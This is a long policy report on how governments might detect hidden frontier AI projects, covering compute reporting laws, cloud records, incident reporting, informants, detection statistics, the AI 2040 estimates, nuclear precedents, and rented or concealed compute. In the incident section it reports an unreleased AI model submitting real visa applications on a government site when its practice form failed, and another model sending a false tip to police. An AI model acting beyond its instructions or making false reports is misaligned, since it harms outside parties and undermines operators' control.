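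The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, including after an alert from its scientific panel. It has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. But the law is aimed at models that companies place on the European market, and it excludes systems used only for military or national-security purposes. An American or Chinese developer that trained a model at home and let only its own engineers use it would probably have no reason to notify the Commission.

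California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. It does not require developers to report the start of a training run to the state, but those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, but need not include the number of chips or the size of the training run.

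An advisory panel to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). That figure would be a better indicator of internal progress than total compute, most of which may go to answering customers' questions.

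The revenue test would also exempt a start-up that raised $10 billion, spent it on chips and sold nothing from sending California these summaries. Anthropic's draft federal bill would address this by covering developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) attributes these thresholds to the company's June framework. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, so a government that gained information under the bill could lose information it receives under those laws.

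New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's thresholds, but it also requires large developers to file an ownership statement with a new state office. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028. Tam's *United States* contrasts these state duties with a federal approach that is still mostly voluntary.

### What cloud companies could report about their customers

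When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has a record of how many the developer used and for how long. If a customer rented 50,000 H100s for 60 days and ran them at 40% of their maximum speed, the chips could perform about 10^26 operations. The cloud company can work this out without looking at the customer's code. But the total would be the same if the customer were running a finished model for users rather than training a new one, and if the customer split the work between two cloud companies, each would see only its own share.

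Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to propose rules based on these records. American cloud companies would have had to report any foreign customer that trained a model above 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information about their own customers, verify each foreign customer's identity, and keep records of addresses, payments and the IP addresses used to reach the account. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order. The remote access rule of November 2026 brings back some of these checks, but only for data centres that use controlled chips to serve customers from listed countries.

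How far American cloud rules could reach depends partly on who runs the world's data centres, because a state can claim authority over its own companies even when they act abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) used public sources to list 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total, and identified each operator's nationality where they could.

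| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these tended to be expensive. They accounted for 75% of the value of projects with known operators. Their share of the value of all projects could range from 48%, if none of the unidentified operators is American, to 84%, if all are.

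Richardson and colleagues studied legal reach and did not test whether operators could or would enforce rules. They acknowledge that several governments may claim authority over the same building, and that actual control depends on enforcement power and the company's cooperation. A host country could forbid an operator to hand over its customers' records. Their list of likely operators also includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space for other companies' servers and may know little about who uses them. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, use investment as a stand-in for compute and cover China poorly, so the 48% is a rough estimate. It is most informative about American allies and much less so about a rival's domestic project.

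### What the June 2026 order requires before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Press reports disagreed about whether it required technology companies to show new AI models to the government before publishing them. The Hungarian news site 444 reported that it did, while the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) called the arrangement voluntary.

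The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports the *Examiner*. Under Section 3, several agencies must design "a voluntary framework" with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The order contains no penalty for companies that don't take part. Congress could still impose a duty, because the clause limits only how officials may interpret that section.

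Coverage under the order depends on a model's capability, whereas the earlier approach used compute. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered after a classified test of their cyber skills. This could identify a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But officials can test a model only if its developer brings it to them, and an outsider who does not know the threshold cannot tell whether a company should have done so. The 30 days would also never apply to a developer that never plans to give partners access.

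The agencies had until 1 August to complete the framework. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that they appeared to miss the deadline, and that the White House later said they had met it but did not reveal the contents or the reviewers. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061), would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties.

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The agency publishes lists of registered services, so foreign governments can see the products and the companies behind them. The rules were written mainly to control content and have no compute threshold. They do not apply to research or internal tools that the public cannot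 use, so a large military project or an unreleased model could be missing from the lists.

### Incident reports

An incident can alert officials to a model they did not know existed. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website between May and August. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The episode gave the government evidence of what an unreleased model could do when its instructions did not fit the situation, which a report on the size of its training run would not have provided.

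The Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force the White House had recently created, told AI companies that they must report such incidents immediately and fix them. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says the group called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but named no way to monitor compliance and no penalty. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But Stan (2026), drawing on a White House account, reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on 15 October.

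Two days later the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The October demand therefore seems to have carried strong political pressure but no general legal duty to comply. Companies that depend on government contracts or export licences may still have found it hard to ignore.

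In November the task force asked agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, because the fear of punishment might discourage reports. An unnamed official described the request to Bloomberg, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Hoefer explains that an honest report may show what failed and when engineers learned of it, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also like to know. Limiting liability may bring in more reports, but it also reduces the penalties companies face for the failures.

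State law carries penalties but defines incidents narrowly. SB 53 covers events such as a death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, and model deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. The visa applications probably fell outside this definition. Federal guidance published in October by the NSA and two other agencies is voluntary but much broader. It defines a control incident as significant action that an AI agent takes without instruction, in breach of its operator's limits or safeguards, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses.

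Deadlines can also give a false impression of how quickly incidents are reported, because California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before any such deadline would have begun. Newsom's panel has proposed cutting the 15 days to 48 hours, but that would not have shortened the time before discovery.

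### Checking the reports

All these duties depend on companies describing themselves accurately, because the regulator cannot measure a training run from outside and the developer holds the logs. Executive Order 14110 would have allowed a simple check, because it required companies to report clusters as well as training runs. If a company had reported 100,000 H100s and one run of 10^26 operations in a year, that run would have occupied the whole cluster for 29 days, or 8% of the year, and officials could have asked what the chips did the rest of the time. The chips might well have been serving customers or running research, but a company that lied would have had to make its answer match its invoices and staff records. The European and Californian laws require information about models but not an inventory of clusters, so their regulators can't make the same calculation.

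Fixed compute thresholds also become less useful over time. When Biden signed his order, 10^26 operations was more than any publicly known model had needed. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading language models grew about fivefold a year, a rate that would make training runs 125 times as large in three years. By late 2026 the chips at Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in under three days. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, and their reports may distract officials from the few that matter. Rising algorithmic efficiency, meanwhile, lets capable models fall below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 takes about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. A new model with that capability would be well below California's threshold and only just above Europe's.

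Governments can change their thresholds, some faster than others. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature acts. The US Treasury has proposed removing compute thresholds from its investment rules.

The number of reports need not overwhelm an agency. Fifteen companies reporting every quarter would have sent Commerce 60 reports a year. It is harder to employ people who can recognise an implausible report. California's reports go to an office that mainly handles wildfires and earthquakes, and New York has put its new AI office in a department that supervises banks and insurers. The European AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, but they had many other duties. Reports of software flaws could be far more numerous because AI systems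 can find huge numbers of flaws, and Faegre Drinker notes doubts about whether the American centre that coordinates these reports could cope.

Outside auditors could supply some of the missing expertise. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones CNA lists is a report to the government. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks to Commerce within 72 hours.

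Auditors may be reluctant to upset the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous, of the auditing non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Newsom's panel suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies. It also suggested that the state license auditors and revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill.

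## Combining the evidence: intelligence, informants and false alarms

A developer that lies to a regulator has to keep its own staff from contradicting it. People who work on a hidden project know what its chips are computing, which photographs and electricity bills can't show, and some know how well its models perform. This makes them valuable to a government that has physical evidence but can't interpret it.

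### What people can reveal

Human sources are most useful for learning what a model can do. Lohn (2026) gave an example in April 2026 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, so Lohn said China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. He added that leading developers held thousands of newly found software flaws, which made them even more attractive targets. A government that steals a model can test it at length. Getting a description from an employee who has used the model is less risky but also less precise.

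A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who understands a project has an independent 0.1% chance a year of telling an outsider. With 100 such people, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. An owner can reduce the risk by telling fewer people. Most of the 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build a bomb, and an electrician at a covert data centre might know only how much power it uses.

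Intercepted communications can reveal links between people and places that don't appear in official records. If a shell company, a chip reseller and an AI laboratory exchange messages every day, the pattern suggests a connection even when encryption hides the contents, though the contents are better evidence of what the chips are for. To avoid interception, a careful owner can cut a site off from outside networks and have its managers meet in person, but a site is hard to isolate if it must exchange data with other sites to train one model.

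*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. It predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely available but also flood agencies with disinformation and noise. AI may also weaken the security of electronic communications, which would help eavesdroppers. Recruiting agents could become more dangerous, because counterintelligence services might use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate. The CIA recruits agents, so it has some stake in the conclusion that human sources will matter more, but the point about noise applies to any agency that relies on intercepted messages.

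Some employees come forward without being recruited. For example, an anonymous tip started the Singapore investigation into diverted servers. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The European AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. These protections help a government learn about companies under its jurisdiction, but they do little for an employee of a foreign state laboratory, who may face prison or worse for speaking to another government.

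Even a government that runs a project may not know everything about it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that staff of a government-led project report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever compute passes set thresholds and whenever they detect worrying capabilities. It also proposes emergency channels, formal ways to dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Such reports would inform only the project's own government.

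If an international agreement lets inspectors interview staff, the inspectors can ask several engineers separately what a cluster did in a particular month, then compare the answers with one another and with the logs. Fifty people will find it hard to keep up the same false story for years. But they may all do so if they fear for their families or if an official sits in, as Iraqi officials often did when United Nations inspectors interviewed weapons scientists.

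Almost anyone can look up hiring and publication records. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. This inference is much weaker in AI, because companies also withhold research for commercial reasons. If 60% of researchers who join a secret project stop publishing, compared with 40% of those who join an ordinary AI company, a researcher's silence raises the odds that they joined a secret project by a factor of only 1.5. Several sudden hires with the same rare skill might be better evidence, unless the project recruits through another company.

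Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement on AI. Three use features built into chips or devices attached to them, and the other three rely on personnel, including whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices. Even working devices would mainly help to confirm that a declared cluster was obeying the rules, since the owner of an undeclared one would have no reason to install them. Employees can expose both rule-breaking at a declared cluster and the existence of an undeclared one.

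Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. They expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one, so a developer might not need any single site large enough to attract attention. A human source would complement the physical evidence here too. If sales records showed that 50,000 chips were missing, for example, a truck driver or technician could reveal where they had gone.

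### Why one positive result proves little

Analysts looking for a hidden site have to examine a great many innocent buildings, and even a good test will wrongly flag some of them. Consider a search with illustrative numbers. One hidden site lies among 20,000 candidates. A test flags a true site 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The probability that a flagged building is the hidden site is then

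0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01 × 19,999) ≈ 0.45%.

The analysts would have about 200 false alarms and, at best, one real discovery. They can do much better by running further tests with the same error rates on the flagged buildings, as long as the tests' errors are independent of one another.

| Positive results required | Expected hidden sites flagged | Expected innocent sites flagged | Probability that a flagged site is the hidden one |
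|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19,999 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 200 | 0.45% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 97% |

Each positive result multiplies the odds that a site is the real one by 90. But each further test can also wrongly rule out the real site, and a search that requires three positive results will miss it 27% of the time.

These gains largely disappear if the tests make the same mistakes. For example, if the first test uses electricity records and the second uses heat images, both may well wrongly flag a cryptocurrency mine, which uses a lot of power and gets hot. If the second test wrongly flags half of the sites that the first wrongly flagged, about 100 innocent sites remain, and the probability that a flagged site is the hidden one rises only from 0.45% to 0.8%.

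Two tests can also miss the same site for the same reason. If each has a 90% chance of flagging the hidden site and they are independent, the chance that at least one flags it is 99%. If both fail under a thick layer of rock, that chance may be no higher than the 90% from a single test.

Reports from human sources can share errors in a less obvious way. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, who had invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. An analyst who counted each report as separate evidence would have become more confident in one man's story with each one. Two agencies that rely on the same informant, or two newspapers that rely on the same official, likewise count as one source.

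Human and physical evidence work best together when one narrows the search for the other. If an informant correctly says that the hidden site is one of 20 buildings in a particular town, a single positive test on one of them raises its probability to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01 × 19) ≈ 83%.

An informant does not need to know anything about AI. A delivery driver who noticed armed guards at a warehouse might provide enough information to narrow the search.

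In practice, analysts usually don't know whether a hidden site exists. If they think there is only a 10% chance that one exists among the 20,000 buildings, a building flagged by two independent tests has about a 4% chance of being the site, compared with 29% in the table. If they inspect every building flagged by the first test and find only innocent ones, the chance that a hidden site exists falls from 10% to about 1%. This assumes that the test detects 90% of hidden sites, but an owner who knows how it works will try to make his site one of the 10% that it misses.

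### Detection over time

The longer a project runs, the more likely investigators are to find it. If they have an independent 30% chance of finding it each year, their chance of finding it within n years is 1 − 0.7^n. That is 66% over three years and 97% over ten, but only about 8% over a single 90-day training run.

Assuming that the years are independent overstates the chance of discovery over several years. Suppose instead that half of all covert projects are careless, with a 50% chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 10% chance. The average in the first year is still 30%. But investigators soon find most of the careless projects, so the ones still hidden are mostly careful. The chance of discovery is then 57% over three years and 83% over ten. Several years without a discovery may therefore mean either that there is no covert project or that there is a very careful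 one.

### The AI 2040 estimates

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most specific estimates of how much compute a state could hide. The estimates accompany *AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's July 2026 scenario for how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. Under the plan, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both could inspect.

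In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, says the group expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. He says most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, similarly say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. The 98.5% figure is far above the 78% that Epoch AI has traced from mostly public information, but Plan A assumes that two powerful governments would open their companies' records.

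The group's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI compute China could acquire by diverting chips without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that the Chinese effort is competent and begins a year before the agreement, and that American enforcement is also competent. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the total, or about 0.5% of the half that goes to AI research and development.

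These figures are easy to confuse. The 1.5% that Alexander describes as untraced would be 3 million H100-equivalents out of 200 million, six times the stock in that branch. *Introducing Plan A* also applies the 98.5% figure to both the world's chips and China's own. If China held a tenth of the world's compute and diverted 1.4% of the world total, it would be hiding 14% of its own chips, and an American official who had heard that 98.5% of China's chips were under inspection would be badly misinformed.

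The group thinks it can tolerate a hidden stock of this size because compute is a main driver of AI progress and the covert project would have so little. According to Alexander, a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would also be hard to hide. At 1 kW each, they would need 500 MW. The owner would have to spread them across about 50 sites to keep each at 10 MW, roughly the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, and more sites would require more staff and deliveries. In the scenario's worst case, the Chinese project avoids some of these difficulties by operating under a hydroelectric dam.

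The group is less exact about detection, but it considers discovery of a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents very likely even with existing methods. By 2040, it expects to be very confident that no covert project exists, because of better lie detectors and technology that can verify what chips are doing without exposing commercial secrets. Nobody has yet built a lie detector reliable enough for this, so the 2040 forecast depends on a future invention. The group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

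### Objections to the estimates

Some critics think the group underestimates China's reasons to cheat. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would benefit whatever happened if it signed the agreement and ran a covert project, because the agreement would slow American progress. The reader therefore thought China was much more than 10% likely to do this. The reader didn't account for what China could lose if it were caught, including the agreement and the enforced tie it provided. But the argument is a good reason not to judge how likely a state is to build a hidden stock by how large that stock could be.

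Others question whether a small share of compute is safe. One reader took the median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents and assumed that running a human brain takes about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100. The reader worried that a covert project could simulate a brain at 100 times normal speed, raise it through 25 simulated years in three months, and then train it in 10,000 different directions. Estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously, and no one knows how to write the software. Still, comparing percentages has a weakness, because a dangerous capability might require a fixed amount of compute however much everyone else has.

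A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superhuman AI. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress and lets compute grow instead, because a covert project can copy an idea more easily than it can obtain a chip. But it requires developers to publish their research, so any breakthrough that got past the regulators would reach covert projects too.

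Hidden chips wear out, which helps the group's case. Another commenter believes most graphics processors fail after about five years. If so, a project that needed more than a decade would lose most of its chips before it finished, unless it could get new ones from factories under joint inspection. The same commenter put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70%, but gave no calculation. The commenter was also defending a different plan, in which governments dismantle the chip industry. The group replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips might matter more under that plan, because no large, monitored AI projects would be ahead of it.

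Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification would not remove the need for trust. The two governments would still have to trust each other's initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settled disputes. This is a serious problem for a search that depends on small differences between large totals. If the counts disagree by 0.3%, or 600,000 of 200 million H100-equivalents, someone must decide whether the difference comes from a secret data centre or a spreadsheet error, and each government will have reasons to prefer one answer.

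The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, has published a more confident assessment. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. This conclusion assumes that countries around the world are cooperating to enforce a pause, so it is of little use for judging what one government could discover about an uncooperative rival today.

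### Covert nuclear programmes

No government has publicly exposed a large covert AI project, so the best historical evidence comes from nuclear programmes. The dates below are approximate because a programme often begins with research that no one would notice.

| Programme | Start | Discovery | Years | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment of uranium with electromagnets | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | A defector, then inspectors on the ground |
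| Iran's enrichment of uranium with centrifuges | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exiled opposition group, in public |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside the building |

Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre during the 1980s, but they checked only the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and undeclared work continued elsewhere in the complex. After the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi defector described the enrichment programme. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the programme's electromagnets while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

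In August 2002 an opposition group announced the existence of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, though Western agencies may already have known about it. Construction at Natanz had begun only about two years earlier. The centrifuge programme had spent some 15 years at smaller sites before it needed one large enough to attract attention. In September 2009 Western governments exposed Iran's next enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, about three years after construction began and before the plant started operating.

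Syria's reactor is the closest parallel to a covert data centre. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for, because Syria had enclosed the reactor in a plain outer structure. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside the building, taken during construction, that showed parts of the reactor core. Israel bombed the building that September.

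The average delay in these three cases is nearly 11 years. If the yearly chance of discovery were constant, it would be about 9%, or 26% over three years, far below the 66% in the earlier example. Three chosen cases are not enough to establish a reliable rate, and they exclude any programme that was never found. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before admitting their existence in 1993, although foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since 1977.

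Suspicions were sometimes wrong. In 1998 American analysts suspected from satellite images that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels unsuited to the purpose. The images justified a visit but would have been a poor basis for anything more drastic.

An agency that wants inspectors to visit a suspect site may lose its source if it explains how it knows about the site. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* suggests that governments use secret information to point international inspectors towards suspicious places without saying where it came from. It acknowledges that such hints are less credible than a full explanation. A rival could also plant false hints to waste inspectors' time or to get them inside a commercial laboratory.

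AI projects differ from nuclear projects in several ways that affect detection. Nuclear work contaminates its surroundings. Inspectors who reached Al Kibar in 2008 found particles of processed uranium even though Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. An owner who removes the chips from a data centre leaves an empty building with a large electricity connection. Enriched uranium also has few lawful uses, whereas AI chips are used at thousands of ordinary commercial sites. And a state with a finished cluster might train a model in three months, then copy it onto a few drives and move it elsewhere, so discovering a project even one year after it starts could be too late.

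Iraq, Iran and Syria had all signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave inspectors some right of access, and much stronger states were watching all three. No comparable treaty covers AI, and the states most able to run a large covert project, the United States and China, have some of the world's best counterintelligence services.

In other respects AI should be easier to monitor than nuclear weapons. A state can mine its own uranium, but almost all advanced chips come from a few factories, so investigators can compare the chips they find with the total in the factories' records. The benefits of secrecy also differ. A country that secretly obtains enough material for a bomb, about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium by international inspectors' estimate, can build one regardless of how many bombs its rivals have. A covert AI project with a fixed stock of chips falls further behind each year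 that the open projects keep growing, unless it discovers something they have missed.

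## How hardware and funding could escape notice

Algorithms also become more efficient each year, so a project needs fewer chips, fewer staff, and less electricity and money to reach a given capability. Eventually, such a project may be so small that methods designed to find large projects miss it.

### How fast the detectable project shrinks

Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If training time stays the same, then

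chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ g^t.

Satellites do not reliably find sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A result that needs 100,000 today would need only 10,000 after about 2.1 years if the requirement fell to a third each year, or after about 1.3 years if it fell to a sixth. Better chips would bring forward the date when satellites could miss such a project, because a site with the same power supply could hold more computing capacity. At the slower rate, the requirement would be about 19,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2028, while a 10 MW site could hold about 50,000 if Google's new buildings in Omaha turn out as efficient as projected.

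Estimates of g vary widely. One of the lower ones, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a sixfold annual fall. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold as a rough best guess. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold annual fall in recent data but predicts about 20-fold for the following year. The ranges in the table are not strictly comparable, because each source defines its range differently.

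| Estimate | Yearly gain (range) | Time for 100,000 chips to become 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 2.3 years (1.2 to 4.0 years) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1× to 50×) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI | 20× (2× to 200×) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |

Ho and colleagues' method helps explain the spread. They measure how much capability rises with compute within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. They then check how far newer models exceed what their compute alone would predict, and attribute the excess to better methods. Only three families, all Meta's Llama models, had enough data. Two of these imply a yearly gain of four or five times, and the third implies 20 times.

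The MIRI estimate is higher partly because it tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. This measure is more relevant to a small project trying to match an existing result. But some models need little compute because they learn from the outputs of larger ones, a technique called *distillation*. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A covert project that relied on distillation would need access to a stronger model, and the company running that model might notice unusual use.

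Some efficiency gains are also larger for big training runs than for small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models using the transformer design found in modern systems and the older design it replaced. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They conclude that progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. But they extrapolated from tiny experiments to runs of about 10^23 operations, and 10,000 H100s could perform 300 times that many in 90 days. Their finding is therefore a better reason to doubt a project with a few dozen chips than one with 10,000.

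### Why the largest projects stay ahead

A project that reaches today's frontier in two years will still be behind, because the frontier will have moved. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency, which it defines to include cheaper hardware. Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the *performance effect*, a given budget buys better performance. The largest developers benefit from this too, so they usually discover new capabilities first.

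The gap can widen even while the small project catches up with the old frontier. Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips, a covert project has 10,000, and both have the same methods. With a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, the covert project matches the leader's present result in 1.3 years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also puts growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If that continues, the leader will be using about eight times as much compute after those 1.3 years, and its compute advantage will have grown from 10 times to about 80 times. With a threefold efficiency gain, the covert project needs 2.1 years to match the leader's present result, and the advantage grows to about 290 times.

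*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to statistically separate the contribution of compute from those of shared progress and individual developers' methods. Compute explained 77% of the best model's performance early in the period and 88% later, while the compute used to train the best models grew almost 5,000-fold. Over roughly the same time, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. The study relies mainly on one test of knowledge and reasoning, and its data end before much of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its post without much growth in training compute, so the leaders' advantage in chips may have become less decisive.

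Whether a model at an old frontier is good enough depends on what a government fears. In a cyber conflict, the side with the stronger model may win even if the weaker model would have been remarkable two years earlier. But a model that can help design a pathogen remains dangerous even when a better one exists. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that biotechnology may favour the attacker in this way. They also describe *performance ceilings*, where extra performance stops being useful and smaller developers catch up.

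A project might also skip training and use a model that someone else has released or failed to protect. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Investigators could not then use the size of the training cluster to learn who was using the model, only to learn about its original developer.

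### Rented compute

A project that rents chips leaves few of the traces that a data centre's owner does, and its bill can look ordinary. In late 2024, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour when it estimated a training cost. At that price, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $43 million, while buying 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $300 million.

Rented clusters can also be large. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* cites a Wall Street Journal report that 36,000 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, were installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. By peak speed, they would count as more than 80,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites could easily find a site that large, but a photograph would not show that the customer was Chinese. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls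 Tighten* reports that in November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell accused the US Commerce Department of leaving this route open despite warnings.

Outsiders sometimes identify the likely user anyway, even before a data centre opens. The New York Times has reported that a Malaysian data centre called A201, due to open in 2027, is expected to supply computing power to a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list*.

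Renting chips through a cloud company is hardest to detect for governments that cannot compel the company to identify its customers. But renting has a serious drawback for a secret state project, because the model would run on machines that an outside company controls, possibly in a country where a rival's intelligence service has influence. Renting therefore suits a commercial developer that wants to avoid export controls better than it suits an army.

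### Parent companies, state budgets and domestic chips

A private parent company can pay for an AI project while leaving few traces in securities filings or investment records. If the parent is a technology company or trading firm, its bank has no obvious reason to report it for buying servers.

Governments can hide even larger sums in their budgets. The United States publishes only totals for its intelligence spending, which exceed $100 billion a year, and 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost less than 0.3% of that. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of American spending on the Second World War, and most members of Congress approved the money without knowing its purpose. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in military spending, asked about one of the project's sites. The secretary of war told him it was secret, and Truman dropped the inquiry.

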